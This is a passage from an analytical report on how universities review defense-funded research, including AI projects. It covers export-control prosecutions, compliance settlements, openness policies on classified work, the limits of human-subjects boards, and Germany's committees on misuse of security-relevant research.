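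After a seven-day trial, a federal jury convicted Roth on September 3, 2008, on 17 counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of illegal exports and one of wire fraud (Justice Department, *Retired University of Tennessee Professor Convicted of Arms Export Violations*, 2008). The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release (Justice Department, *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*). On appeal, Roth argued that his data were not yet military because the next tests would use commercially available aircraft. The court held that the controls applied at every stage because the project's final goal was to put actuators on military drones. The court also held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List.

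Witherspoon reached the right conclusion, but Roth ignored it. Her review also came only after the project was well under way. Because the Air Force's contract was with a company, the work could easily reach a university laboratory without an export control officer having read the terms.

Penn State and Georgia Tech got into trouble over computer security. Some defense contracts require universities to protect computers that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. A university that falsely reports its compliance may be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties. Insiders can file the suit on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds.

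Penn State agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle claims involving 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Defense Department or NASA (Justice Department's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*). The government alleged that between 2018 and 2023 the university had failed to put required controls in place and had misrepresented when it would do so. The whistleblower, Matthew Decker, a former chief information officer of the university's Applied Research Laboratory, received $250,000.

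Georgia Tech's research corporation, which signs most of the university's research contracts, agreed in September 2025 to pay $875,000 to settle allegations about Air Force and DARPA contracts (Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*). The government alleged that a cybersecurity laboratory had no antivirus software until December 2021, and that the university had reported a security score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that did not exist. The settlement was under 3 percent of the more than $30 million that the two contracts had brought in. Georgia Tech denied the allegations throughout. It did not admit liability, and the government did not require it to change its practices, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

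The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024), which is one side's account, cites former employees who said that researchers who brought in a lot of contract money were treated like "star quarterbacks" and could resist security rules they found burdensome. It also says that a senior contracting official had warned that the score would be misleading. According to the complaint, Georgia Tech's vice president for research oversaw the sponsored-research office and was also president of the corporation that signed the contracts. The university received 78.3 percent of the overhead, and the corporation received the rest. Under this structure, anyone at Georgia Tech who wanted to enforce a costly rule worked under an executive responsible for bringing in contracts.

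Georgia Tech's main legal defense was that it had been doing fundamental research, so the security requirements did not apply. The government disputed this, and the parties settled before the court ruled. It therefore remains unclear how far the fundamental research label protects a university against security terms in its contracts. Arnold & Porter's *School's Back in Session* (2025) notes that the government did not allege that anyone had stolen data.

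### "The export office cleared it"

Clearance by the export control office counts as university review in a narrow sense, and a dean may cite it when answering complaints about a defense grant. Someone other than the researcher has read the terms and could have stopped the project, and at Brown the office can enforce an outright ban. The review also protects things that critics of military research care about, such as the right to publish and foreign students' places in research groups.

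The export control officer asked whether foreigners may see the work, not whether the university should do it. Export law does consider harm, but mainly the harm that would follow if foreign states or their armies obtained the technology. The officer's review does not cover what the US Air Force might do with it. A detector that any army can use passes easily because it is openly published. A project to protect hospital networks from hackers could be delayed for months if the sponsor supplied restricted data about past attacks. The dean's critics would probably find the detector more morally troubling than the hospital project.

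The sponsor's review does not answer the critics' question either, even when both reviews are careful, because the department is checking whether the researchers are safe to fund.

The dean might reply that an administration should judge only whether research is lawful. Elected governments decide what armies are for, and nobody elected the vice president for research to revise those decisions. Export control officers know the regulations but have no special knowledge of ethics. More importantly, if an administration can refuse lawful research on moral grounds, one president may block a drone project and the next may block research on abortion or climate change, perhaps under pressure from legislators. The University of Chicago's 1967 Kalven report is the usual reference for this kind of restraint. It held that criticism of society should come from individual professors and students, and that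 the university should normally stay neutral so they can speak freely.

This is a serious argument, and the danger to academic freedom is probably its strongest part. But it is an argument against reviewing a project's purpose, so the dean can't also use it to show that such a review took place. If the administration leaves the moral question to individual researchers, the accurate answer to the complaint is that the university checked whether the project was legal and the professor decided the rest.

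Universities also restrict research that the law allows. Brown refuses some research that a license would permit, and many universities refuse legal classified work. One can argue that these rules protect the openness a university needs to function, and that judging a weapon's purpose is different. That distinction is coherent, but it relies on more than lawfulness. The Kalven report also allows for exceptions. It recognizes that a university has to act as an institution when it receives funds, and that in rare cases such an action may conflict so badly with basic social values that the university must weigh the consequences. An export control office isn't set up to recognize those cases.

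## Rules on openness and classified research

When a university refuses classified work that the law would allow, it is usually applying an openness rule, which bars research that the university could not publish freely or open to everyone on campus. Harvard University's *Openness in Research Policy* (2014) bars classified research and any contract that gives the sponsor a right to approve publications. In Stanford Magazine's *Ties That Bind* (2008), Ann Arvin, then Stanford's dean of research, said that under any contract the work can't be classified, students from any country must be able to take full part, and the researchers must be free to publish.

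An openness rule concerns the terms of the research, while a ban on military work concerns its sponsor or purpose. A ban on military work would prohibit the aerial-images project because the Air Force is paying for it. An openness rule would allow the project because the professor can publish everything and her foreign student can do the work. The openness rule would prohibit a drug company's trial if the company could suppress the results.

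People sometimes conflate classified research with weapons research. In 2000, an assistant dean of research told Stanford News that the university did "no classified or weapons research". The university's openness policy covers classified research but doesn't mention weapons.

### What counts as secret

The faculty senate adopted Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969) during the Vietnam War, and the current version dates from 2016. A project counts as secret under any of three conditions:

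- Some part of the documents that set it up is not freely publishable.
- The sponsor is likely to hold back publication for more than about 90 days.
- The work depends on confidential data so central that a group member without access couldn't take part in everything intellectually significant.

Stanford also refuses secret theses, and the dean of research may approve longer delays to publication in some cases.

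For AI, the condition about data probably matters most. Stanford lets an investigator use export-controlled information only if it is peripheral, meaning that colleagues without access lose nothing intellectually and the results stay publishable. If a professor trained a network on the Air Force's unpublished drone pictures, a student without access to them would miss the central part of the project, and the Air Force might object to releasing the trained network. Stanford would have to refuse the project. If the group trained on public images and one colleague ran a final check on the restricted ones, Stanford might allow it. An export control officer could satisfy the law with a license or a technology control plan, but the project could still violate an openness rule.

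### Who decides the exceptions

Illinois State University's *Classified Research*, last revised in 2011, bars the university from signing contracts for research "for the purpose of killing, maiming or incapacitating human beings" in warfare. It also bars contracts that hide the sponsor or purpose, or that require outside approval before publication.

Researchers may request an exception to any part of the policy by writing to a review committee of four: the university's head of ethics and compliance, two research administrators and a professor appointed by the academic senate, who is the only member the faculty choose. The committee makes a recommendation and the provost decides. The restrictions must be relatively minor, and important scholarly, scientific or educational benefits must outweigh them. This test is sensible for a delayed publication but makes little sense for an exception to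 the clause on killing.

Faculty have much more power at the University of Washington. The university's *Classified, Proprietary, and Restricted Research* requires a Faculty Council on Research to review proposals that would limit participation, access or publication. This executive order grew out of a senate vote in 1969 and a faculty referendum in 1970. The council recommends approval only if the project's merits clearly outweigh the restrictions. It considers whether the work draws on abilities unique to the university, has very substantial scholarly benefits or provides a very substantial public service. A proposal need not meet all three criteria. The contract terms themselves must be unclassified.

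The council votes by majority, normally within four weeks, and before the university sends the proposal to the sponsor. The researcher or a group of at least 10 percent of the voting faculty can appeal to the faculty senate, and senior administrators may then take the matter to the regents. Each year the council reports every restricted project to the senate with its title, sponsor, outcome and a short justification. The procedure still applies to classified work. According to the University of Washington's *Classified Research*, the sponsored-programs office needs the council's approval before it accepts classified funding.

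This is a strong review by most of the tests in the first section. It comes early, the faculty can block a project, and outsiders can see the results. Its weak point is coverage, because administrators decide which proposals to refer, and the council and the research office can agree to exempt whole categories. The university runs the Applied Physics Laboratory, a Navy-sponsored affiliated laboratory, so a single exemption could exclude a lot of military work from review. The annual report must list exemptions, so a professor can at least check them.

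Administrators at the University of Illinois wanted more classified work. In December 2014 the vice president for research proposed replacing the Urbana campus's 1968 policy on classified research with one for all three campuses. Jorge Villegas, who chaired a conference of the campuses' senates, wrote that the university had to "more aggressively compete" for national security money, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Campus committee to review classified research policy*. The university had already obtained a security clearance for all three campuses. Under the draft, a campus's vice chancellor for research could approve a classified contract after a security office reviewed it, provided the work didn't compromise the university's educational mission. The faculty would have no vote on individual contracts. The provost at Urbana expected few students to take part because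 the projects would be specialized.

At the request of the senate's leaders, the vice chancellor for research at Urbana set up a committee to study the draft, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign Senate's *Senate Minutes* (2015). The Chicago campus approved a policy on classified and restricted research in May 2017, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Policies Approved During the 2016-2017 Academic Year*. Urbana-Champaign has no policy with such a title in its current index, but it does have one on controlled unclassified information, the category of sensitive data at issue in the Penn State and Georgia Tech settlements. *Use of Controlled Unclassified Information in Research Projects* allows two administrators to jointly approve exceptions. The campus's Applied Research Institute offers to take on open, proprietary or classified projects.

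Faculty sometimes support such changes. The University of Maryland's senate voted 98–14 to allow restricted research case by case, according to The Diamondback, a student newspaper. In May 2026, the University of New Mexico's faculty senate and president approved its *Classified Research Policy* (2026), which covers students and visiting scholars as well as professors.

### The Army computing center at Stanford

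In April 2007 Stanford announced that it would lead the Army High-Performance Computing Research Center, a five-year, $105 million program in computer modeling and simulation. The center was moving from the University of Minnesota to Mountain View, near Stanford. Stanford's partners were three other universities, a private company and NASA. The research was basic, but the Army expected it to help develop lighter vehicles, improve battlefield communication and detect chemical and biological agents.

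That spring, 60 faculty members (65 by Inside Higher Ed's count) signed a letter asking the faculty senate for an open discussion. They argued that the Army manager's power over the center's agenda looked like a veto, which would break Stanford's rules. They also wrote that the Army wanted "more efficient, and ultimately more lethal, methods of waging war," and that the center's programs for schoolchildren might turn out to be a "feeder system" for military careers. The signers had not seen the approved proposal, which wasn't public, so they relied on the Army's call for proposals. An assistant to Stanford's president replied that the letter was political and that professors were free to choose their funding.

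Arvin said she understood the alarm, because the call described futuristic weapons. But she said the call set out what the Army hoped to gain and did not govern the research. An Army officer would keep track of the work but could not veto it. Army scientists would decide whether a result had a military application, without involving Stanford's researchers.

The senate's Committee on Research took up the letter reluctantly. Its chair, the civil engineer Stephen Monismith, told Stanford Magazine that the committee wasn't supposed to vet research and that "we shouldn't be looking over each other's shoulders". On May 1, 2008, he reported that the agreement did not conflict with the openness policy. It would involve no classified research on campus or by Stanford faculty, no security clearances and no limits on publication. The committee also warned that if the Army tried to classify the research,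 Stanford would probably have to end the agreement, despite the hardship to researchers, according to insideHPC's *Um, what were they expecting from an Army contract?* (2008).

Stanford Magazine's *No Conflict Found in Army Agreement* (2008) noted that the committee did not address the ethical questions. Monismith said this was because the senate had already had that debate over tobacco. In 2007, after a federal court found that tobacco companies had used sponsored research to deceive the public, the senate considered refusing their money. Opponents asked which industry would be next. Stanford's president, John Hennessy, pointed out that the Department of Energy, which ran the nuclear weapons laboratories, also paid for much of the physics department. The ban failed, 10–21. A few weeks later the senate unanimously clarified the rules on individual responsibility. Stanford University's *Principles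 Concerning Research* now makes each researcher responsible for ensuring that funding sources and "perceived applications" fit their own conscience and professional ethics. The university is supposed to allocate its resources on scholarly and educational merit, without speculating about whether the results might be used immorally.

The committee was therefore following Stanford's policy. But the tobacco debate did not settle the question in the letter. Senators had argued over whether to take money from a dishonest industry, and nobody objected to the one study it was then funding, on cardiovascular health. The professors who wrote about the Army were worried about what the sponsor would do with the results. Even the chair of the committee that proposed the tobacco ban had called it a rare exception to academic freedom, so the senate could have rejected the ban and still debated whether weapons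 research warranted an exception.

The committee also reported late, about a year after Stanford announced the contract, when ending it would have cost colleagues their funding. Bernard Roth, the mechanical engineering professor who led the opposition, was still dissatisfied, partly because of the summer programs for high school students.

*AHPCRC* (2008), a public brochure from the Army High Performance Computing Research Center, describes the center's later work. Stanford researchers worked on wings for small surveillance drones and on plastics that could replace the metal in cartridge casings. Others simulated bulletproof fabric and the spread of a biological agent after an attack. The group studying how projectiles penetrate plastic was extending its methods to bone and soft tissue injuries, to improve treatment. Little of this work was AI, but an openness rule would apply to a machine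 learning program in the same way.

### Moving the work elsewhere

Many openness rules apply only on campus. For example, under the policy in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *University Committee Faculty Working Group on Classified Research Final Report* (2014), if a restricted project doesn't deserve an exception, the university will decline it, stop it or consider moving it off campus.

The Wisconsin group listed universities that had put classified work in affiliated laboratories, including MIT with Lincoln Laboratory and Johns Hopkins with the Applied Physics Laboratory. According to the University of California's *Performance of Classified Research*, the university does classified work at two nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos, and off campus at its oceanography institute. Moving classified work to such sites has a legitimate academic purpose, because it keeps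 secrecy out of courses and dissertations. It also lets a university truthfully describe its campus as open while running a large classified laboratory a few miles away.

Students and professors who never visit a distant laboratory are also unlikely to ask questions about its contracts. The University of Maryland put a language center, funded mainly by the National Security Agency, in a guarded research park. The Diamondback reported that about 80 percent of the center's work was unclassified and one floor was set aside for students, but few of them went there.

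After antiwar protests, Stanford's faculty senate banned classified research in 1969, and the university gave up the Stanford Research Institute in 1970. At the time the institute held $28.7 million in military contracts and the university $16.4 million. Stanford had set up the institute in 1946 to do contract research. By 1965 the government supplied 82 percent of the institute's revenue, more than three-quarters of it from the military, according to *The Cold War and American Science*, a history of MIT and Stanford. The institute's research included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand.

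The institute continued as an independent organization, now called SRI International. In February 1971 activists alleged that it was still using Stanford's computing center for war research. A purchase order in the April Third Movement's *Historical Archive* shows that the institute had an account there and had arranged to close it that month. Giving up the institute resolved the conflict with Stanford's openness policy, but the research continued, and the faculty lost any say they might have had over it.

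In an affiliated laboratory, AI work is reviewed mainly by the laboratory's managers and the sponsor. Martin writes that the Pentagon usually reviews each designated center every five years before renewing its contract, and funds it without competition so that it can respond quickly to military needs. Much of the work comes as individual tasks under one large contract, so a campus office that reads new proposals may never see a separate proposal for an AI project. A professor without a security clearance couldn't review a classified project either. A human-subjects board still has to approve studies of people, but the sponsor is usually the only outside reviewer of the work's purpose.

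Secrecy is only part of the reason these laboratories exist. The University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies, which builds AI-driven virtual humans to teach military leadership, has produced more than 2,000 peer-reviewed publications. Its stated aims include increasing soldiers' "lethality". Most of its published work could probably be done on campus under an openness rule.

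### Openness as a stand-in for ethics

Administrators rarely present openness as a moral test. John Etchemendy, Stanford's provost in 2008, defended the ban on classified work by arguing that a university exists to discover and spread knowledge, which secrecy prevents. Still, a dean answering critics may cite the openness rule as a reason to be comfortable with defense money, and this argument has some merit.

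A rule against secret research is easy to apply because reviewers can read the contract without predicting how an army will use the results. The rule applies equally to the Army, a tobacco company and an environmental charity, so administrators are less likely to block research because they dislike it. It also excludes some of the work that critics fear most. Stanford adopted its ban after the disclosure that engineering laboratories on campus were doing secret military research.

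Openness also lets people debate whether a project is appropriate. Illinois State gives this as a reason for refusing secret contracts, since colleagues need to know a project's purpose to have that debate. The Stanford professors could write their letter because the Army had published its call. If the program had been classified, they would have had much less information on which to base their objections.

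Like export control, though, the rule can block morally acceptable research and allow objectionable research. It would block the hospital-security project if the data on past attacks were secret, but allow a program that taught simulated drones to hunt vehicles, as long as the group published its code and admitted students from everywhere.

AI makes the second kind of error more likely. The most secret parts of a military system are often the training data, the list of targets and the performance of the finished product. A company or government laboratory can add these after a university group has published the general method. An openness rule would catch the later work if a university did it, but not the earlier research that made it possible.

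Publishing research does not show who chose its subject. *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, an article based on a study of Stanford's 111 defense contracts and grants, objected to letting standards from outside science heavily influence which projects go ahead. A group can publish every result and still have spent ten years on questions that the Army picked. On part of the moral objection to military research, Monismith said he would think twice about opposing work that might save the life of a former student from his dormitory, who had taken part in the invasion of Iraq as a Marine. That is a reason to approve of some military research whether or not it is open.

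Some universities consider ethics when they review classified research. Under the University of Virginia's *Procedures for conducting classified research at UVA*, the main criteria for approving a classified proposal are that it fits the university's mission and does not compromise basic human dignity. An open project with the same military aim would not go through this review.

The rule now faces pressure from the opposite side as well. A writer in The Stanford Review, a student publication, called Stanford's opposition to classified work "deeply hypocritical" because the university tolerates secrecy about foreign funding. The writer argued that allowing classified projects would help create more companies like Palantir and the arms maker Anduril. In Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War*, Curt Langlotz, a senior research official at Stanford, wrote that people should openly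 ask about autonomy, surveillance and accountability in military AI, without deferring entirely to government or companies. Stanford's openness policy doesn't require anyone to ask those questions before the university signs a contract.

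## Ethics committees: protecting participants and judging misuse

Most research universities have at least one ethics committee, and a dean who can't answer a question about military AI with the openness rule may point to that committee instead. How much the committee can help depends on its job. A human-subjects board, which Americans call an institutional review board (IRB), protects the people studied in research. A misuse ethics committee judges the harm that research results could do. Germany has more than a hundred misuse committees, often called KEFs after their German initials. Some funders also screen proposals for ethical problems, as the European Defence Fund does for military research.

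### Human-subjects boards

American boards work under the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies have adopted in nearly identical form. The defense version replicates the others, according to the Department of Defense's *Directorate of Human Research Protections*. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' version, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), a board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the university. It can approve a study, require changes or refuse it. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it hasn't. The board therefore has some of the strongest formal powers of any reviewer on an American campus.

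Before approving a study, the board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study is likely to produce. Under the same paragraph of the rule, 46.111(a)(2), the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks it is responsible for.

The rule's example of a long-range effect is an effect on public policy, which suggests that the limit is useful for protecting controversial research. Without it, a board member who disliked a welfare reform could block a study of whether the reform worked. Controversial research needs that protection, but the limit also covers military uses. It is also one-sided, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit but may not count the harm someone could do with that knowledge as a risk.

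Many defense projects never reach a board because they have no human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom a researcher gathers information about through direct contact, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. People whom an army might later use the results to find don't qualify. Operational activities that an agency authorizes in support of defense or intelligence do not count as research under the rule. A study that uses only publicly available information about people can be exempt, which matters for AI groups that train models on photographs or posts from the open web. A study done for a federal agency with records the government collected for another purpose can also be exempt, if it complies with certain privacy laws. That exemption might apply to the intercepted messages in the summarization grant.

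### What defense money adds

The Defense Department adds its own requirements in Instruction 3216.02, which it last changed in July 2025. Michigan State University's *MSU HRPP Manual Section 2-2-A* summarizes them for researchers. The requirements apply to classified and unclassified studies in every budget category, including "basic research."

Most of the additions address soldiers' habit of following orders. Officers and supervisors may not try to influence subordinates to take part, and they may not be present when researchers recruit them or ask for their consent. If a study poses more than minimal risk and the researchers recruit in a group, the board must appoint an ombudsperson, an independent advocate who attends and checks that the researchers explain that taking part is voluntary. The consent form must mention the defense funding and warn soldiers if taking part could affect their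 fitness for duty or lead them to lose a security clearance. To decide whether a study poses minimal risk, the board compares it with the ordinary risks of daily life, and it can't count the dangers of a soldier's job among them.

A defense official then reviews the university's paperwork, including paperwork for exempt studies. If a university breaks the rules, the department can withhold payment, end the award or write to the publishers of the resulting articles. The department also has rules against conflicts of interest among its own staff. For example, the Department of the Air Force's 2024 supplement to the instruction bars program managers from reviewing studies they support.

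In June 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) issued requirements for outside institutions, including one for studies with human subjects that involve AI tools. Researchers must document that the protocol provides for the department's ethical principles for AI, even if the study is exempt from full board review. Those principles, which the department adopted in 2020, call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means roughly that people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.

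This requirement goes a little beyond protecting participants, because a principle like governability concerns the system as well as the experiment. However, it applies only to studies with human subjects.

### A study of soldiers and a targeting model

If an engineering group wants soldiers to wear sensors on a three-day march so that it can train a model to predict exhaustion, the board reviews the plan in detail because the soldiers are human subjects. It will probably ask how the group would spot heat injury, who can see the heart data, and how a sensor reading that reveals an irregular heartbeat could affect a soldier's career. Commanders must approve the study, and the platoon's sergeant must stay away from the recruiting session. If the Air Force laboratory funds the study, the group must also address the AI principles. These steps may take months and will probably improve the study.

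Another group trains a network to find missile launchers in satellite images so that an air force can strike them. The group doesn't interact with any soldiers, and nobody in the images is identifiable, so the project has no human subjects and the board doesn't review it. At most, the university may have to send the defense official a written finding that no human subjects are involved. People near a launcher face far greater danger than anyone on the march, but they are not taking part in the research.

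If the second group asked twenty image analysts to try out the software, the board would consider the analysts' privacy, their eyestrain and whether they felt free to decline. It could not weigh what happens after an analyst clicks on a launcher. Similarly, the board can protect the soldiers who wear the sensors on the march, but it can't object that an army might use the finished model to keep other exhausted soldiers fighting.

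The boards are not at fault for this. The rule refers throughout to the Belmont Report of 1979, which a national commission wrote to protect people in research. Boards are good at asking about consent forms and side effects, but few members would claim to know much about air strikes. IRB approval is therefore a poor answer to someone worried about a weapon, and saying that the project did not need approval is a worse one. For this reason, Stanford considers harm to society in a separate procedure, the Ethics and Society Review.

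### The German misuse committees

German universities have set up ethics committees for security-relevant research (KEFs) to judge whether research could be misused, a question American boards have to leave out of their reviews. The German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funder of university research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences, recommended these committees in 2014. A joint committee of the two organizations surveys the KEFs and writes templates for them. The latest version is DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* (2026), a guide with a model statute attached.

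The guide starts with "security-relevant research", meaning work that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. Almost any field can produce such work, so the committees concentrate on research "of concern", where the misuse could be immediate and the possible damage is considerable.

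Misuse is "immediate" if no substantial further steps stand between the result and the harm, which is not the same as the harm happening soon. To judge this, a committee considers the skills, expertise, equipment and other resources that a misuser would need, and how long the misuse would take as a result. The misuser may be a stranger, a government or one of the researchers.

The joint committee's report, *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), includes case studies that show how hard it can be to judge misuse. In one, researchers took software that normally screens candidate drugs for toxicity and set it to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had proposed thousands of substances, most of them previously unknown and some possibly suitable as weapons. Anyone who wanted to use one would still have to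 synthesize it and test whether it was stable, which would be hard for an amateur but much easier for a state with a chemical weapons program.

### Sixteen questions

The guide then lists questions for researchers and committees to work through. Researchers answer the opening four to decide whether they should consult a committee:

1. Can they rule out, on present knowledge, that the work is security-relevant?
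2. Could their partners or funders bring security-relevant risks?
3. Might any law stand in the way, so that a compliance office has to deal with the project as well?
4. Is there reason to worry that knowledge will leak, or that a state or other actor will gain improper influence through a collaboration?

The committee considers the next seven as it works on the case:

5. Does it have the expertise to assess the work, or does it need outside help?
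6. Can it describe the benefits and risks concretely enough to weigh them?
7. What are the researchers, their partners and the funders trying to achieve?
8. How likely is it that the results will spread and lead directly to misuse?
9. Does the work create or increase a risk, or have others already published something comparable?
10. How much damage could misuse do, and are there countermeasures?
11. What harm could come from not doing the research?

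It reaches its conclusion with the last five:

12. Is it highly probable that someone could immediately misuse the results to do considerable harm?
13. Does the project fit the values of the German constitution and the institution's own rules?
14. Would conditions, or a different plan for publication, reduce the risks enough?
15. Should the committee look at the project again at a later stage?
16. How can it make the researchers more aware of the ethical issues?

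The joint committee's 2020 version asked researchers whether their project was likely to be security-relevant. Researchers now have to consider whether they can rule out security relevance, which should send more projects to the committees if they take the wording seriously. The question about leaks and improper influence is also new and reflects political concern with research security. The DFG and the Leopoldina have declined to add red lines because they think each case needs its own judgment.

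If the computer scientist with the aerial images worked in Germany and had a grant from the German defense ministry, an ethics committee would probably approve her project, though she could hardly rule out misuse. An outsider might retrain her published network on pictures of tanks within days, so the misuse could well count as immediate. Under the eleventh question, the guide specifically mentions harm in ongoing military conflicts, and a committee might reasonably think of Ukraine. But many similar detectors are already free to download, so under the ninth question her project would barely increase the risk. The University of Lübeck's committee has advised on a similar project, which used AI to analyze images from helicopters in order to rescue people in distress. The committee's representative acknowledged that others could misuse the results.

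The ninth question deserves some suspicion for AI research. Many groups publish small improvements to the same methods, so comparable work nearly always exists. Each group can truthfully tell its committee that it adds almost nothing, yet after ten years the detectors are much better. A committee that reviews one project at a time has no good way to account for this cumulative effect.

A larger difficulty is that the definition covers misuse, and an army that uses a detector for lawful defense is arguably using it properly. The guide contains little on this beyond a remark that people can often misuse defensive measures for attack. A committee can still consider the sponsor under the second, seventh and thirteenth questions. The thirteenth matters most if the institution's rules include a civil clause, as at the Technical University of Darmstadt, whose ethics commission uses a checklist for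 it. Without such a rule, a committee that objects to a defense ministry's intended use must argue that the use is unethical in itself. Committee members from across Germany discussed that problem in Munich in September 2024, and debated whether institutions could still justify a blanket refusal to work with the Bundeswehr, Germany's parliament-controlled armed forces.

KU Leuven, in Belgium, avoids part of the difficulty because its Ethics Committee on Dual Use, Military Use and Misuse of Research treats military use as a separate category. A reviewer can discuss a defense project without first showing that anyone would misuse the results or that the army in question is doing anything wrong. The reviewer may still have no objection to the project.

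### Conditions and the researcher's last word

A German committee that finds a real risk will usually look for a way to reduce it, and the guide suggests nine measures. Researchers can change the method or scope of the project, or choose staff and partners more carefully. They can publish later, leave out sensitive details or share them only on request. They can secure laboratories and data, consult outside offices such as the IT security department, document the risks, and train the people involved. They can report unexpected risks during the project, and the committee may then withdraw its approval. The last measure is to give up the project.

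In the United States, a university that writes some of these conditions into a contract could lose the fundamental research exclusion or break an openness rule like Stanford's. The German guide acknowledges that other researchers can't check withheld work, and it reserves withholding research entirely for special cases. A researcher can easily get opposite advice from reviewers worried about misuse and those worried about secrecy.

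Under the model statute of December 2025, a committee's vote is meant to help researchers reach an ethical decision but does not bind them. They remain responsible for the project whatever the committee decides. Because the German constitution protects freedom of research, a binding ban on lawful work would be legally delicate. The moral argument against binding votes is that a professor who could say "the committee approved it" might stop thinking about the matter.

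In other respects the statute describes a fairly serious procedure:

- The committee has at least five members from different disciplines. At least one should be a lawyer and one an ethicist, philosopher or theologian.
- The academic senate, or an equivalent body, appoints them, usually for four years. Nobody may instruct them how to vote, and members with a stake in a project must stay out of the decision.
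- Researchers *should* apply before starting work that may be security-relevant. The committee can also open a case itself after a tip, and researchers must then give it truthful information and access to documents.
- The chair makes a preliminary check within about two weeks. If the case needs a full review, that should take no more than four weeks.
- Approval in the preliminary stage requires unanimity. In a full review a majority is enough, but an abstention counts as a vote against.
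- If the committee votes against a project or attaches conditions, it must give reasons. It sends its decision to the institution's leaders as well as to the researcher.

An ethics committee's advice can carry more weight when its vote goes to the institution's leadership. At the Jülich research center, near Cologne, researchers must consult the committee about security-relevant projects, and the office that handles outside funding makes sure they do. The committee's vote goes to the executive board, which makes the final decision. In one case, the committee voted against energy research with a military partner from a third country because the center has a peace clause, the terms of publication were unsettled, and the partner might have developed the product mainly for military purposes.

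Jülich is a national laboratory, but the arrangement would also work at a university. It only requires the funding office to hold each file until the committee has seen it.

### What the committees have decided

By the end of 2025 Germany had more than 120 KEFs or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 research institutions. At about a third of the institutions, an ordinary ethics committee for research on people does this work. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, who run the joint committee's office, found that the forms those committees use still deal mainly with the welfare of test subjects.

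In four surveys covering 2016 to 2023, the institutions reported at least 124 cases. Committees advised outright against nine of them, or 7 percent. The surveys don't separate military or AI cases from the rest, so they can't be used to calculate a refusal rate for defense-funded AI.

It counted at least 30 projects:

| Result or detail, 2022–23 | Projects |
|---|---|
| Approved without conditions | at least 7 |
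| Approved with conditions | 11 |
| Advised against entirely | 2 |
| Known to be in biology | 7 |
| Known to be in engineering | 6 |
| Known to be in computer science | 2 |
| No field given | 15 |

Many of the conditions concerned germs. Committees asked researchers to return to them with any risky results on potentially pandemic pathogens before publishing, recommended stricter laboratory safety measures than the state authority required, or advised against creating new variants.

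Both outright refusals involved armed forces or the arms industry. In one, possibly the Jülich case, the committee concluded that an energy project was clearly an arms collaboration. In the other, the Chinese partners were known to work with the Chinese military. A committee also advised partly against a simulation software project because the researchers planned to work with an American and Chinese company that had close military ties. In an engineering project with an obvious dual use, the sponsor's terms made the work look like contract research, and the committee referred the researchers to the institution's board and the responsible federal ministry.

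In both refusals, the committees objected to who the partner was and what the partner wanted. With the pathogens, where the danger lay in the results themselves, they looked for safeguards. Two refusals are too few to establish a pattern, but a committee reviewing a military AI project would probably give more weight to who the partner is than to the algorithm.

### What a low refusal rate shows

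A 7 percent refusal rate could reflect deterrence, with researchers dropping doubtful plans before they apply, but deterrence only works on people who know about the committee. The institutions' contact persons for this kind of research rated their committees' visibility at under 50 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and a quarter of them rated it under 30. Only half said that their institution had information about the subject on a website. Deterrence is plausible at Jülich, where the funding office enforces the rule, but hard to believe at a university where most professors have never heard of the committee.

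Self-selection seems a better explanation. Researchers mostly decide for themselves whether to apply, so the 7 percent covers only those who chose to. Some applicants will be unusually conscientious, and others need a vote because a publisher or funder wants one, which the DFG and the Leopoldina say is increasingly common. Researchers who expect a refusal have little reason to apply. Applicants may also change or withdraw an application before it is refused.

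The conditions are the best evidence that the committees affect research. In 2022 and 2023 they approved more projects with conditions than without, and a researcher who redesigns an experiment to meet a condition has been influenced even though the statistics show an approval. American human-subjects boards work in much the same way, and they are not considered powerless just because they seldom refuse outright. But an American board can suspend a study that departs from the approved plan, while a German committee can only withdraw its endorsement. The survey asked how each committee voted and why, but not whether the researcher complied, so it is unknown how often the conditions worked.

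The committees' weakness is more visible in their resources than in their membership or advisory role. Members told the joint committee that complex cases stretch them to their limits on top of their teaching and research, and most universities can't give them staff. Members are colleagues of the applicants and their votes don't bind anyone, but a committee that only gives advice can vote no more easily because it isn't taking away anyone's grant. If anything, that should make refusals more common.

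The low number of cases is more worrying than the number of refusals. The whole country reported 124 cases in eight years, which is about 15 a year and fewer than one for every two institutions over the entire period. The 30 projects in the latest survey came from only 11 committees, although the responding institutions had 59. Most of the others apparently had nothing to report in two years. Only about half of the contact persons replied, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert assume that the real number of cases is significantly higher. Even if it were three times as high, the typical committee would see a case only every few years and have little chance to get good at judging them.

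The joint committee has a more reassuring explanation, that research of concern is rare at universities, and the Leopoldina repeated it when it announced the report. That may be right, particularly under a definition that requires both immediate misuse and considerable damage. But surveys of committees can't establish it, because they count only the projects that researchers chose to submit, and a committee that nobody knew about would also report few cases.

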